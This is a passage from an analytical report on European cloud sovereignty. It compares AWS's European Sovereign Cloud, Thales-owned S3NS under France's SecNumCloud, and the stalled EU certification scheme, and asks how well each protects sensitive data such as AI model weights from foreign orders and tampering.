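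The software comes from the rest of AWS. In June 2025 Amazon promised that authorised European employees would have independent access to a replica of the source code needed to maintain the services. By the launch it had added the condition "in exceptional cases", which it did not define in the announcement. A local copy would help these employees keep the services running if they lost contact with the parent company. The copy does little to help outsiders verify what the software does, because Amazon did not extend the promise to customers or outside auditors.

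### What backs each promise

AWS's many promises about this cloud rest on very different kinds of evidence. The table groups them by the strongest evidence for each.

| Strongest support | Promises |
|---|---|
| Architecture that outsiders have tested | Accounts, identity and management systems are separate from ordinary AWS |
| Independent audit report | AWS has put in place its German companies, its operation by EU residents and its controls on where data goes |
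| Contract term | Only staff in the EU run the systems; customer content stays in the EU unless a binding order requires otherwise; AWS operators cannot read data on running machines; customers get twelve months' notice of closure unless the law requires it sooner |
| The company's word | All operators will be EU citizens; European staff can get at the source code in an emergency; the software contains no hidden means of access |

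Chris Farris, a contributing analyst at the industry association Cloud Security Alliance, tested the service on launch day, and Mogull, the association's chief analyst, published the results the next day. Farris found that the partition was separate and that most major services worked, including virtual machines, storage and Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. About 90 of AWS's 240 services were available, according to heise online's *Amazon's EU Cloud*.

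Mogull was most bothered by the absence of IAM Identity Center, the tool companies use to manage staff logins across all their AWS accounts. Without it, a company must connect its login system to each account separately. Mogull expected many users to fall back on long-lived access keys, the biggest source of compromised AWS accounts. The missing tool made the sovereign cloud somewhat easier to misconfigure at launch than the ordinary one, despite its stricter design. The sovereign cloud also had only one region, in Brandenburg, so customers could not move their work to another if it failed. Mogull advised customers to keep their deployments small at first.

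Tests like these establish only the separation visible to customers. Mogull writes that partitions can communicate over the internet but otherwise share nothing. But Becker (2026), in *AWS*, writes that the sovereign cloud also uses AWS's worldwide private network in normal operation. Vetted copies of source code and software updates come in through a transfer gateway, and according to AWS a small amount of approved routine information goes out through it.

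In a Hacker News post quoted in InfoQ's *AWS Launches European Sovereign Cloud amid Questions about U.S. Legal Jurisdiction*, an AWS engineer in the United States wrote that they can see nothing that happens in the sovereign cloud, even in a service their own team develops. To fix a fault there, the team has to relay instructions through a colleague in Europe, and a repair that would normally take a day or two can take a month. InfoQ does not name the engineer, but the complaint is more convincing than an advertisement would be, because the engineer admits a drawback. It also suggests that developers in the United States still write software for the cloud and guide its repair, which European staff carry out.

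Since the launch, outside auditors have issued two reports on the cloud, which AWS says cover 69 services. One follows SOC 2, an American accounting standard for reports on service companies' controls. The other follows C5, the cloud security catalogue of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). Both are Type 1 reports, in which the auditor judges whether suitable controls exist on a given date. Only a Type 2 report covers whether the controls worked over a period of months.

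The SOC 2 report covers sovereignty, including the European corporate structure, operation by EU residents, the rules on data location and the separation from other regions. The auditors examined these using controls mapped to the Sovereign Reference Framework, which AWS wrote. An auditor can therefore confirm that AWS has built what it said it would, but not that this is enough to withstand a foreign government. CCS Insight's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud Launch* (2026), an analyst firm's assessment, advises buyers to ask what the auditor's report leaves out. AWS also obtained seven ISO certificates for the region by adding it to the company's global management systems, so the certificates are poor evidence that the region is independent of the global company.

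Customers can read the audit reports by signing in to their accounts, but they have no automatic right to send in their own inspectors. Under the addendum, a customer exercises its right to audit by instructing AWS to carry out its regular yearly audit, for which AWS chooses and pays the auditor. The customer can ask for a different arrangement and can leave if AWS refuses. These terms apply only to personal data, so a model developer whose weights did not count as personal data would have to negotiate its own audit rights.

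The rest of the addendum makes firmer commitments. AWS warrants that only its EU staff operate the services, provide support and control the technical systems, and it states that personnel outside the EU have no technical means to access customer content. These terms apply automatically to every account in the sovereign cloud, but not to AWS's consulting and training services. A customer could sue over a breach, a remedy that a press release does not offer. That may be adequate for an ordinary database, but a court cannot restore the secrecy of model weights once they have been copied.

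AWS promises in its service terms that operators cannot read data on running machines. Its Nitro hardware and software is supposed to enforce this. NCC Group, a security firm that AWS engaged, reviewed Nitro's design and found no mechanism in it that would give AWS staff access.

No comparable evidence covers the software as a whole. InfoQ lists as open questions whether anyone has audited it for backdoors and whether code written in the United States could contain a means of remote access. The BSI helped design the cloud, and its president, Claudia Plattner, said at the launch that the agency would closely monitor how AWS implemented the security and sovereignty features. Such monitoring is a useful outside check, but it is a smaller job than reading the code of dozens of services, which AWS keeps changing.

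### An American order to Amazon.com

If an American court orders Amazon.com to produce a European customer's files stored in Brandenburg, the company cannot refuse under the CLOUD Act on the grounds that the files are abroad. The court therefore has to decide whether Amazon.com controls them.

Amazon.com owns the German companies. Under German law, the owner of a GmbH can normally instruct and dismiss its managing directors, although they must not follow illegal instructions. The German parent company's articles of association give extra rights to the directors and the advisory board. A judge might accept these as real limits on Amazon's control, or might see them as rules that Amazon adopted for its own subsidiary and can amend. The second view seems more likely, because otherwise any American company could easily put its records beyond a court's reach by adopting similar rules.

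AWS's first defence is a contractual procedure for handling government demands for customer data. AWS promises to try to redirect the authority to the customer, to notify the customer if the law allows, and to challenge any order that is too broad or conflicts with EU or national law. If the challenge fails, AWS will disclose only the minimum that the order requires. AWS also promises to keep content in the EU, with an exception for a "valid and binding order of a governmental body". The addendum does not limit this exception to European bodies, so it can also apply to American orders.

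AWS also relies on operational separation, so an executive in Seattle would need someone in Europe to fetch the files. Its employment terms require European staff to follow EU and national law, and the company trains them to handle such requests and tells them how the law protects whistleblowers. A Hacker News user quoted by InfoQ suggested that Amazon could tell the American authorities that its European employees had refused. A US court could still hold Amazon.com in contempt, so a refusal in Brandenburg would not settle the dispute.

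Sceptics in the same discussion replied that Amazon could send American employees to Europe for the job, or disguise the purpose of its instructions to local staff. Sending Americans would breach the warranty about who operates the systems, unless they already lived in the EU and worked for a European AWS company. A disguised instruction is the more serious possibility. If European staff regularly make repairs on American developers' advice, as the engineer's post suggests, an instruction to install a diagnostic tool would not look unusual.

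The third defence is technical. AWS told the French deputies that it can hand over only what it can reach. It says that many of its core services, including virtual machines, key management and a secure messaging service, give operators no means of reaching customer data, but it does not claim this for every service. For the sovereign cloud as a whole, AWS says only that its operators in the EU are the only AWS staff who can access customer content, which implies that they can access some of it. An order would be most likely to succeed against content that these operators can access and that the customer has not encrypted with keys AWS cannot use.

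Many critics think these measures are irrelevant as long as Amazon owns the cloud. In November 2026 Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said in a television interview that American providers were now building sovereign solutions from which no data would leak. The internet activist Markus Beckedahl replied that the same corporation is behind the German company and its German staff, and that the CLOUD Act covers subsidiaries. In *Souveränitäswashing erreicht die Bundesregierung*, Beckedahl (2026) also doubts that German employees would protect anyone from the National Security Agency, and compares the sovereign cloud to a light cigarette, which feels more sensible but leaves the dependence unchanged. *Scientific simulation meets AI sovereignty and the CLOUD Act* (Anthony, 2026) cites a guide that graded seven hyperscalers on control and found that none had an answer to the CLOUD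 Act.

Six months after the sovereign cloud opened, Airbus decided to move 70 critical applications from AWS to Scaleway to shield sensitive data from American law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Airbus moves critical apps off AWS to a French cloud*).

Unlike the critics, Mogull concludes that Europeans can use the cloud without worrying about American meddling, because its legal, technical and managerial structures strongly isolate it from American influence, even under the CLOUD Act. This is a judgement about how those structures would work under pressure, which launch-day tests could not examine.

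The critics have the stronger argument about legal duty, since AWS's own contract provides for disclosure. Mogull has a point about practice, because an order is harder to carry out and keep secret when it needs the cooperation of several Europeans with a legal reason to refuse than when a single engineer in the United States could fulfil it. How much this helps a customer depends on how much of its data European operators can read, and on whether the authority is willing to pursue Amazon for months over one set of files.

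### The regions that Chinese companies operate

AWS has separated itself further from its cloud in China. Chinese law restricts foreign companies from running cloud services, so AWS supplies the technology and two independent Chinese companies, Sinnet in Beijing and NWCD in Ningxia, operate the regions. InfoQ cites a cloud architect, Ivo Pinto, who considers China an even better comparison for the European cloud than GovCloud, AWS's partition for the American government. The Chinese and European clouds both give customers separate accounts and a separate control plane, but the European operator is American-owned.

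The contracts also differ. A customer in the Ningxia region accepts the service terms of the local operator, Western Cloud Data (NWCD). Under those terms, the Chinese company can ask a customer to take down content it reasonably believes to be unlawful, and the customer has two business days to comply. In Brandenburg, Amazon companies hold the customer's contract, employ the operating staff and own the machines.

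If an American court ordered Amazon.com to produce a file stored in Ningxia, Amazon could argue that NWCD holds the file and that Amazon cannot command NWCD. Amazon could not dismiss NWCD's directors or instruct its engineers. The court might still ask what Amazon's agreements with NWCD entitle it to, but the case that Amazon has control would be much weaker than in Germany.

The arrangement that provides this protection also exposes customers to the Chinese state, which can give orders to a Chinese operator directly. A foreign customer may be worse off overall. An independent European operator would pose a milder form of the same risk, since European governments also have intelligence services and courts that issue secret orders. Customers of an independent operator must also still trust Amazon's software. A hidden weakness in an update could do as much damage in Ningxia as in Brandenburg,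 although an operator with its own management has less reason to install a suspicious update.

### Effect on the provider's four powers

Local operation helps most by limiting who can read customer content. If AWS keeps its contract, engineers outside the EU, who make up a large part of any hyperscaler's technical staff, cannot read it. Engineers inside the EU still can where a service allows it, so they remain within the trust boundary, and EU residence or citizenship does not stop them from taking bribes. A model developer worried about theft benefits because fewer people have access and because an outsider who has broken into AWS's American systems must take more steps to reach the weights. The developer gains little protection against a corrupt technician in Brandenburg unless Nitro works as AWS describes.

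The arrangement makes compelled disclosure slower and easier to notice, but still possible. Local operation also brings the staff more firmly under German authority. A French or German customer may not mind this, but an American AI developer that moved its weights to Brandenburg would be exposed to German courts and agencies as well as American ones.

AWS has put its most visible effort into preventing interruptions. Because the control plane is separate, a failure or a command in ordinary AWS should not stop the European cloud. In October 2026, AWS ran the European cloud for several hours without the company's global network and called the exercise successful. But Amazon can still close the cloud, though it must give customers twelve months' notice, or only as much as is reasonably practicable if the law requires the closure.

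Local operation offers little protection against harmful changes to the software. European staff control the systems on which updates run, and AWS promises to test, approve and log changes. The staff could refuse an update they knew to be harmful, but they would first have to recognise it among a constant flow of legitimate changes from the people who wrote the software and understand it best. The addendum gives customers no right to inspect or delay an update.

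This is a greater weakness for secret model weights than for most of the records European ministries keep, because a single altered component on the right machine could copy all the weights. AWS now offers AI models on Bedrock in the sovereign cloud, starting with open-weight ones. Anyone can already download those weights, so hosting them does not test whether the cloud could keep secret weights safe.

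## Local ownership of licensed technology at S3NS

In France, Google has taken on roughly the role that AWS has in China. It supplies the software, and S3NS, a company it does not control, runs the cloud. S3NS belongs to the French defence and electronics group Thales. As in China, an American court would find it much harder to treat the operator's files as the supplier's. Unlike the AWS clouds, S3NS also has a formal finding by a European state that its service is protected from non-EU law.

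That finding comes from ANSSI, the French state's cybersecurity agency, which qualifies cloud services under a standard called SecNumCloud.

### Limits on foreign owners and suppliers

ANSSI published the first draft of SecNumCloud in 2014. The current version, 3.2, *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022), mainly added rules to protect against foreign law. A provider must have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in an EU member state. Companies based outside the EU may not hold more than 24 per cent of its capital or votes individually, or more than 39 per cent together, directly or through other companies. Two American funds with 20 per cent each would therefore disqualify a provider. If the shares they hold are listed on a stock exchange, only foreign holders who have had to declare their stakes count, which French law requires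 from 5 per cent.

Foreign shareholders are also barred from having a right, under a contract or the company's articles, to veto decisions or to appoint most of the members of a governing body. Foreign holders with 39 per cent could still block a change to the articles if they voted together, because such a change requires two-thirds of the votes cast in a French public limited company. But they could not appoint the management or give it orders.

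These limits would be easy to evade if a French company could pay an American one to run its cloud, so ANSSI regulates suppliers too. A supplier based outside the EU, or controlled from outside it, must have no technical means of obtaining the data the service handles. ANSSI's definition of this data covers customers' files, but also administrators' identities, infrastructure logs, certificates and access settings, which would help an intruder find the files.

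Every supplier must also leave the provider with "operating autonomy", unless the supplier is itself qualified. ANSSI defines operating autonomy as the ability to keep the service running with the provider's own skills, or with services available from at least two other companies. The definition covers running a cloud but not developing its software. Only Google develops Google Cloud, so S3NS could not find two other companies to take over its development, but it can still qualify if its own engineers can operate what Google has delivered.

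The provider must store and process data within the EU and administer the service from there. Customer support may come from outside the EU, but a support engineer there can see customer data only if the customer first agrees, and must work through a gateway where a vetted employee watches every action and can stop it.

### How ANSSI evaluates a service

On 30 April 2026, ANSSI's director general, Vincent Strubel, told the National Assembly's inquiry into digital dependence that SecNumCloud has 1,200 checkpoints (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2026).

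A provider chooses which services to submit for qualification, so it can sell both qualified and unqualified clouds. Before the evaluation, it must hire a security firm approved by ANSSI. The firm tries to break into the interfaces that customers use to administer the service. If the service offers more than bare infrastructure, the firm also checks how the provider has configured its systems. Evaluators then compare the service with the standard and report to ANSSI, which decides whether to qualify it.

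After that, the provider must commission at least one approved audit a year, and another after any major change that could affect the service. ANSSI can also conduct its own audits, and customers can complain to it directly. The provider hires its yearly auditor, as AWS does. A SecNumCloud qualification is still much better evidence of protection from foreign law, because the French state wrote the sovereignty criteria, while AWS wrote the framework that its auditors applied in Brandenburg.

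The evaluation is weaker on software. For infrastructure and platform services, the audit programme includes a source code review only if the provider has developed software itself, and only for the security functions. S3NS did not develop Google's code, so this requirement does not appear to cover it. ANSSI does require that an auditor be able to read the code of the tool the provider uses to inspect incoming software. An auditor can therefore confirm that S3NS's inspection tool is sound without having examined the software that passes through it.

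### Thales as operator and Google as supplier

Thales and Google set up S3NS in 2022. Thales' *S3NS announces SecNumCloud qualification for PREMI3NS, its trusted cloud offering* calls it a company that Thales fully controls, while *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*, also from Thales, calls it a joint venture with Google. Both can be true if Google is a minority shareholder, since the SecNumCloud standard would cap its stake at 24 per cent and deny it a veto.

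S3NS has nearly 200 employees in France. Its main service, PREMI3NS, is a separate copy of Google Cloud in French data centres, and Thales says only S3NS staff operate it. Customers get Google products such as virtual machines, file storage and BigQuery, a tool for analysing large datasets. About 30 organisations tried the service before it qualified. The electricity company EDF chose it for strategic data, and Thales uses it for its own internal systems and sensitive engineering work. A leak could seriously harm a defence contractor, so Thales's own use is a modest sign of confidence, though Thales also has a commercial interest in the service.

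ANSSI's *Décision de qualification d'un service* (2025), dated 17 December, qualifies S3NS's cloud for three years. The qualification covers infrastructure, platform services and containers, which are applications packaged with everything they need to run. Thales counts more than twenty services within that scope. The decision attests that the service offers protection from non-EU law, while Thales's press release uses the stronger word "immunity".

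### From Google's release to the customer's machine

Google changes its cloud software every day, so keeping its staff away from the machines would achieve little if it could still install new code on them at will. SecNumCloud requires a provider to be able to inspect incoming software and delete it, using dedicated equipment in a zone walled off from the rest of the infrastructure. Victor Vuillard, the technical and security director of S3NS, has described to Thales how the company does this:

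1. S3NS intercepts each Google update and redirects it to a "quarantine", a separate cloud environment that contains no customer data.
2. Automated tools take apart each binary, the compiled file that a machine runs, and check it against a series of security criteria.
3. S3NS runs the new version and observes how its behaviour differs from that of the previous one.
4. S3NS decides whether to install the update in the environment that customers use.

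About five million system components go through updates each year, or almost 14,000 a day. Even if all of the company's employees did nothing but check them, each would have about 70 a day to examine. Software must therefore do nearly all the checking, and people can look closely only at what it flags.

Two well-known attacks suggest what such a filter might catch or miss. In 2024 someone hid a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool used on most Linux systems. Part of the malicious code was in the packaged release but not in the public source code. Andres Freund, a software engineer, found it after noticing that logins had become about half a second slower, a kind of difference that comparing two versions can reveal. The 2020 attack on the American firm SolarWinds would have been harder to catch this way, because Russian intelligence had planted code in an update to the firm's network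 software that could lie dormant for up to two weeks. An attacker targeting S3NS could also write code that does nothing until it finds customer data, and so behaves normally in quarantine.

S3NS can also read Google's source code. Thales says this helps it audit all the software and hardware layers in depth, and Strubel told the deputies that the French teams analyse the code systematically. But reading the code is only useful if the binaries S3NS receives were compiled from it. The surest way to check is to compile the source independently and compare the result with those binaries. Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, asked whether S3NS aimed to be able to rebuild the software from source. Strubel's answer covered inspection and testing but not rebuilding. He also conceded that reviewing code doesn't reveal every vulnerability.

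Careful inspection delays updates, many of which repair security holes. Attackers often exploit a hole on the day it becomes public, so every hour a fix spends in quarantine leaves customers' machines exposed to a known weakness. S3NS has to balance the risk that Google's update is malicious against the much more common risk that somebody else will attack the old version.

SecNumCloud also requires a provider to be able to inspect and delete any data leaving the infrastructure, such as billing information or the logs that help a supplier diagnose a fault. A corrupted update that got through quarantine would still need a way to send data out past these controls. Like RAND's limits on output, they protect model weights better than most secrets because the files are so large. They are less useful for the encryption key that protects a stored copy of the weights, because a key is a few dozen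 bytes long and could fit inside a billing record.

### What the qualification does and does not protect against

Strubel told the deputies that SecNumCloud does not guarantee protection of data against the cloud operator. It guarantees that the operator protects the data against others, and it requires the operator to be European. The standard itself warns that it offers only contractual commitments, not strong technical guarantees, against access by the provider. It advises customers who want more protection to encrypt their data with keys they control.

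Strubel added that even encryption is insufficient when the cloud has to process the data, as it does when it runs an AI model. He does not consider confidential computing reliable or widely applicable enough to remove the need to trust the provider. SecNumCloud therefore leaves the cloud operator inside the trust boundary and regulates who that operator may be.

Strubel was much more confident about foreign law, and called the qualification the highest level of guarantee available against it. The foreign supplier has no access to the data and does not help run the service day to day, so a foreign government cannot use the supplier to obtain the data or switch off the cloud. Strubel contrasted this with 5G mobile networks, where the equipment supplier has to intervene directly. No arrangement with a local operator could solve that problem, so some suppliers had to be excluded. Local ownership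 therefore works only if the operator can run the supplier's product without the supplier's help.

The qualification does not protect against a lasting loss of updates. Strubel said such a loss would be a major problem for any type of cloud, because security deteriorates quickly without updates. The inquiry's final report, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête* (Assemblée nationale, 2026), reaches the same conclusion and describes the weakness as especially serious for services built on an American company's software.

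SecNumCloud is also limited as a security standard. ANSSI tells customers in a leaflet that it ensures robustness against the most common cyberattacks. The standard is for data whose loss would have significant consequences, and the French government's own restricted information needs further measures. ANSSI also warns that virtualisation is not equivalent to physical separation. A developer could rent from a fully qualified cloud and still fall far short of RAND's highest security level.

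### Objections to "hybrid" clouds

French politicians call S3NS a "hybrid" offer because it combines a French operator with American technology. Five weeks before S3NS qualified, the National Rally deputy Alexandre Loubet argued in a written question to the government, *Renforcer la souveraineté numérique de la France*, that such offers only look French. He feared that official approval would lead customers to choose them in the belief that they were sovereign, which would hold back the development of a truly European cloud.

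Strubel thinks the category is misleading because every SecNumCloud service relies to some degree on non-European technology, such as operating systems, databases or virtualisation software. Even OVHcloud, the French provider often held up as the alternative, runs one of its qualified services on software from VMware, an American company. Strubel also found it ironic that S3NS checks Google's updates far more closely than French ministries and companies check Microsoft's, which install themselves almost automatically on their computers.

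The degree of dependence matters, even though he is right that no provider is free of American software. A provider that loses one component may be able to replace it, and if the component is open source, others can legally continue its development. S3NS depends on a single company for most of its platform. OVHcloud (2026) says that its newest qualified service, SNC Cloud Platform, uses open interfaces and open-source standards, which should make the service easier for customers to leave and for others to maintain. Loubet's objection is mostly about industrial policy, however. A different choice might have strengthened European industry in ten years, but that does little for a customer worried about secrecy today.

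Two similar ventures use Microsoft's technology. Bleu, owned by the French companies Orange and Capgemini, offers Microsoft's Azure cloud and 365 office software in France. It was not yet qualified on 30 April 2026, when Strubel described S3NS as the only qualified hybrid. In Germany, the software company SAP owns Delos, which is meant to provide the same Microsoft products to public authorities. In September 2025, SAP and OpenAI chose Delos as the platform for an AI service for German public employees that was due to launch in 2026.

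Delos operates in Germany, which Strubel said has not chosen a certification as demanding as SecNumCloud and prefers scores and several levels of control. He considers scores useful for measuring dependence but unsuitable for judging exposure to foreign law, because a provider is either subject to that law or not, and a good average can hide complete exposure. The French government does not recognise Germany's C5 catalogue as equivalent to SecNumCloud, according to a written answer published by the Assemblée nationale. France has tried to have limits similar to SecNumCloud's adopted across the EU, but has so far met strong resistance.

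### From recommendation to legal duty

For years SecNumCloud was government policy, set out in a 2021 circular from the prime minister, and ministries could find ways around it. A law of May 2024 made the policy a legal duty for particularly sensitive data. According to an Assemblée nationale document, the law covers the state's administrations, its agencies and some other public bodies, including the Health Data Hub. An implementing decree followed on 14 April 2026.

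The last step was an order by the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, that makes SecNumCloud 3.2 compulsory when a private company hosts the state's most sensitive data in a cloud (Boero, 2026, *La norme de sécurité SecNumCloud 3.2 devient obligatoire*). The order took effect about ten days before OVHcloud announced its third qualification on 1 September (Boero, 2026, *Le géant français OVHcloud décroche la prestigieuse qualification SecNumCloud*).

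Under the French government's draft of the decree, an administration that had already started a project with an unqualified provider could ask for an exemption, limited to 18 months if a suitable service was available. Now that S3NS is qualified, ministries that want a hyperscaler's range of products have one lawful way to get it, so Loubet's warning about the market has more weight than when he wrote it.

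### OVHcloud and the Canadian police

SecNumCloud's ownership limits are meant to keep foreign authorities from reaching a provider through its shareholders. OVHcloud shows that these authorities can also reach a provider through its business abroad. The company is French and its founder, Octave Klaba, still runs it, but it has 46 data centres on four continents and a subsidiary in Canada.

In April 2024 the Canadian federal police obtained an order requiring OVHcloud to hand over subscriber and account data linked to four internet addresses. The servers were in France, Britain and Australia. OVHcloud objected that the police should use the legal assistance treaty between Canada and France. French officials supported the company and warned that direct compliance would break a 1968 French law. That law forbids companies to give commercial or technical information to foreign authorities outside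 treaty channels, with a penalty of up to six months in prison. In September 2025 an Ontario judge upheld the order, ruling that a company doing business in Canada over the internet is present there for this purpose. OVHcloud asked a higher court to review the decision.

The order raises the same issue as Microsoft's Irish dispute, but between different countries. At least some of the servers could not have been part of a SecNumCloud-qualified service, because the standard requires data to stay inside the EU and two of the three countries are outside it. The order therefore does not show that SecNumCloud failed, but the standard would not have prevented it. ANSSI limits who may own a provider and what its suppliers can reach, but it does not forbid a provider or its parent to have customers, staff and subsidiaries in other countries. ANSSI seems aware of the problem, since even a qualified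 provider must list the remaining risks from foreign laws on data collection and, on request, give customers its assessment of the risk that non-EU law applies to their data.

The same reasoning applies to S3NS through Thales, which does business in the United States and Canada. An American judge might ask whether Thales, which fully controls S3NS, also controls the company's files, just as a judge would ask about Amazon.com and its German subsidiaries. Thales would still be harder to compel than Amazon, whose whole leadership is within an American court's reach. Thales has its headquarters and most of its management in France, where obeying the order could be a crime, and the court could threaten only the part of its business within reach. European ownership therefore makes a foreign order easier to resist, but "immunity" would require a provider whose whole group stayed out of foreign markets,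 and few companies large enough to run a modern cloud do.

### When a European operator is sold

A provider's ownership can also change after a customer has started using it. Solvinity, a Dutch company, hosts DigiD, the system people in the Netherlands use to log in to government websites. In November 2025 the American IT company Kyndryl announced that it would buy Solvinity. The purchase would have given the public bodies that used Solvinity an American provider they had not chosen, with the same machines and staff as before. The Dutch government blocked it.

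France has a similar power to intervene. Strubel told the inquiry that whenever a foreign investor wants to buy into a French cybersecurity company, the economic security service asks ANSSI to assess the risk. ANSSI sometimes opposes a deal, but if the investment is below the legal threshold for review, it can warn of the risk but cannot object. Customers can't count on this protection, because it depends on a government's willingness to offend an investor and perhaps the investor's government.

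Customers can also protect themselves by contract. The French platform provider Clever Cloud has a change-of-control clause, a type of term that gives the other party rights, such as leaving early, if a company changes owner. SecNumCloud requires similar protections. A provider must formally tell its customers within a month about any legal, organisational or technical change that could affect its compliance with the rules on foreign law. If the provider loses its qualification, customers can end the contract without penalty. They also have a right to recover all their data in a usable format, and the provider must give 21 days' notice before erasing its copies.

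This is a reasonable way out for a ministry. Moving a large system takes months or years, but until then the records are no more exposed than those of other customers of American clouds. The same exit may come too late for a developer protecting model weights, because a customer might not hear of a sale until a month after the new owner took over, and the weights could have been copied long before then. The developer would need notice before the sale closes, and the ability to withdraw its keys and shut down its machines on the day it closes.

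### Which powers pass to Thales

The table compares an ordinary Google Cloud region with PREMI3NS, assuming that S3NS operates the service as Thales and ANSSI describe.

| Power | Ordinary Google Cloud | S3NS |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Google's staff | S3NS's staff |
| Compelled disclosure | American authorities, through Google | French authorities, and foreign courts with a hold over Thales |
| Alteration | Google writes and installs changes | Google writes most changes; S3NS decides whether to install them |
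| Interruption | Google can stop the service at once | S3NS can stop it at once; Google can stop sending updates |

Of the powers that pass from Google to S3NS, the ability to read customers' data passes most completely. This gives AI developers a benefit that European ministries have no reason to consider. Google trains frontier models itself, so a rival that rents its machines puts its weights within reach of a competitor's staff. Thales, which owns S3NS, does not train frontier models. But S3NS's administrators can be bribed or threatened like anyone else's, and a company of 200 people may find it harder than Google to staff a security team that can resist a hostile state.

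Local ownership adds the least protection against harmful changes to the software. S3NS can refuse an update that it recognises as harmful, which is an improvement over Brandenburg, where the engineers who write the software and those who install it work for the same group. But S3NS can't refuse updates indefinitely.

It is uncertain whether the American government could force Google to write such an update. The closest test came in 2016, when the FBI obtained an order for Apple to create software to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the government dropped the matter after getting into the phone another way, so no appeal court ruled on it. Google's update would also have to pass inspection by people outside American jurisdiction who have strong reasons to publicise what they find. Compelling an update is therefore slower and riskier than serving a disclosure order on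 an ordinary cloud provider, though a patient intelligence service might prefer to plant a flaw that looks like a programmer's mistake.

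## The dispute over foreign-law immunity in the EU cloud certification scheme

Other countries have no duty to recognise SecNumCloud, which is a French qualification. Since 2019 the EU has been trying to write the European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services (EUCS), whose certificates would be valid in all 27 member states. The scheme remains unfinished, largely because governments disagree about immunity from foreign law. A provider has this immunity if no foreign authority can lawfully order it to hand over data or stop service. Supporters consider immunity a security property, like encryption, that a certificate should attest, while opponents consider it a political judgement about which countries' companies may sell to Europe's most sensitive customers.

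Under the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, ENISA drafts a scheme at the European Commission's request. The Commission then adopts it as an implementing act, a type of secondary rule that a committee of member states can block but that the European Parliament does not vote on. A scheme can have up to three assurance levels, called basic, substantial and high.

Certification is voluntary, but two rules make the contents of the EUCS important. The NIS2 Directive, the EU's cybersecurity law for critical sectors, lets member states require hospitals, energy companies and similar bodies to use only certified services. National schemes also lose their effect once an EU scheme covers the same services (Eckhardt and Hoffmann, 2025, *EU Cloud Certification at an Impasse*). An EUCS without immunity rules could therefore displace SecNumCloud, unless France relied on a narrow security exception.

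### From disclosure to exclusion and back

The Commission asked ENISA for the scheme on 9 December 2019, mainly to replace a patchwork of national standards. ENISA published its first draft a year later, stating explicitly that the scheme should not restrict where providers kept data or which country's law applied. Providers only had to disclose both. At the high assurance level, they also had to list the places from which they provided support, for publication with the certificate.

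After a public consultation, the Commission asked ENISA to add a clause at the highest level to keep data out of non-European jurisdictions. Seven governments objected in a joint paper in July 2022. ENISA went ahead, and a draft leaked in May 2023 split that level into CS-EL3, for business-critical data, and CS-EL4, for data whose exposure was likely to harm public order, public safety, human life or health, or the protection of intellectual property. ENISA's examples included defence secrets, medical records and trade secrets. Frontier model weights, which developers keep as trade secrets, would fit that description.

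The sovereignty requirements, modelled on SecNumCloud, were in a new Annex J:

| Subject | CS-EL3 | CS-EL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign orders | The provider assesses the risk from non-EU law, tells customers on request what risk remains, and promises to consider only requests based on EU or national law | The provider also takes technical and organisational measures to ensure that it does not comply with any other request |
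| Location | Customers can choose an option in which all locations are in the EU | All storage, processing and management are in the EU, with narrow exceptions for support; customers can choose an option without the exceptions |
| Staff | Only staff in the EU, or staff supervised by a vetted employee living there, can access customer data | The same |
| Control | No requirement | The provider has its registered office and global headquarters in the EU, and no non-EU company has effective control of it |

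ENISA took its definition of control from EU merger law, under which one company controls another if it can exercise decisive influence over it, with no fixed percentage. SecNumCloud's ownership caps of 24 and 39 per cent are easier to check but easier to structure a deal around. The AWS cloud in Brandenburg could have sought CS-EL3 but not CS-EL4, because Amazon is headquartered in Seattle. S3NS would have had a much better chance of reaching CS-EL4.

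At every level, the contract had to be subject to the law of a member state, and only EU courts could settle disputes under it. Such a clause governs disputes between a provider and its customer and does not stop an American court from serving an order on the provider.

By December 2023 the Netherlands was leading a group of twelve member states that opposed the draft. In March 2024 ENISA produced a version that dropped Annex J and returned to a single high level, but kept the clause on contract law and the duty to disclose locations. According to Bômont, this version left sovereignty to national regulators. In September 2024 the Council of the EU, where member states' governments meet, urged the Commission to speed up, but the Commission still did not adopt the scheme.

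### Whether a foreign order is a security threat

Supporters of immunity argue that ordinary security controls do not protect customers from a lawful order to the provider. Vetted administrators, access logs and encryption with provider-held keys protect against intruders, but under such an order the provider's authorised staff extract the data themselves. On this view, a certificate that covers every technical control but ignores foreign orders omits the one event that defeats all those controls.

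The Cybersecurity Act gives this argument some support. A scheme must protect data against unauthorised access and disclosure, and the Act's definition of a cyber threat covers any circumstance or event that could harm the users of a system. But whether a disclosure is "unauthorised" depends on which law applies. If a provider obeys an American warrant, an American judge has authorised the disclosure, but EU law may forbid it.

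The seven governments replied that immunity would bring political criteria into a technical scheme. The objection is also practical, because an auditor can test whether a provider has encrypted a disk and look up its shareholders, but cannot test whether a judge in New York would claim jurisdiction over the provider. An auditor applying Annex J could therefore confirm only facts from which a customer might infer immunity, and the Canadian order against OVHcloud suggests that this inference can be wrong. Propp (2023) notes in *Oceans Apart* that OVHcloud held the French certification although its American affiliate acknowledged that the CLOUD Act might require it to produce data stored outside the United States.

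The supporters' claim is also too broad, because a foreign order does not defeat encryption when only the customer holds the key. They are right that exposure to foreign orders is a security property, since it affects who can read the data. But Annex J could establish only that a foreign order was less likely to reach the provider, which is well short of immunity.

The process also had a legitimacy problem, because the Commission had asked a technical agency to draft a rule that could exclude most of the market, and elected members of the European Parliament had no vote on it. In October 2023 the Parliament's industry committee backed amendments to give the Parliament a larger role in certification, as Agence Europe's *MEPs agree to give European Parliament more power over European certification schemes* reports.

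### Whether customers can assess it themselves

Supporters also argue that customers need a label because they cannot assess a provider's exposure to foreign law for themselves. Eckhardt and Hoffmann describe cloud security as a "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot tell a secure service from an insecure one will not pay extra for security, so providers have less reason to invest in it. Legal exposure is even harder to judge than technical quality because it depends on shareholdings, contracts between affiliates and orders that courts may keep secret. A hospital's purchasing department cannot realistically investigate all of these.

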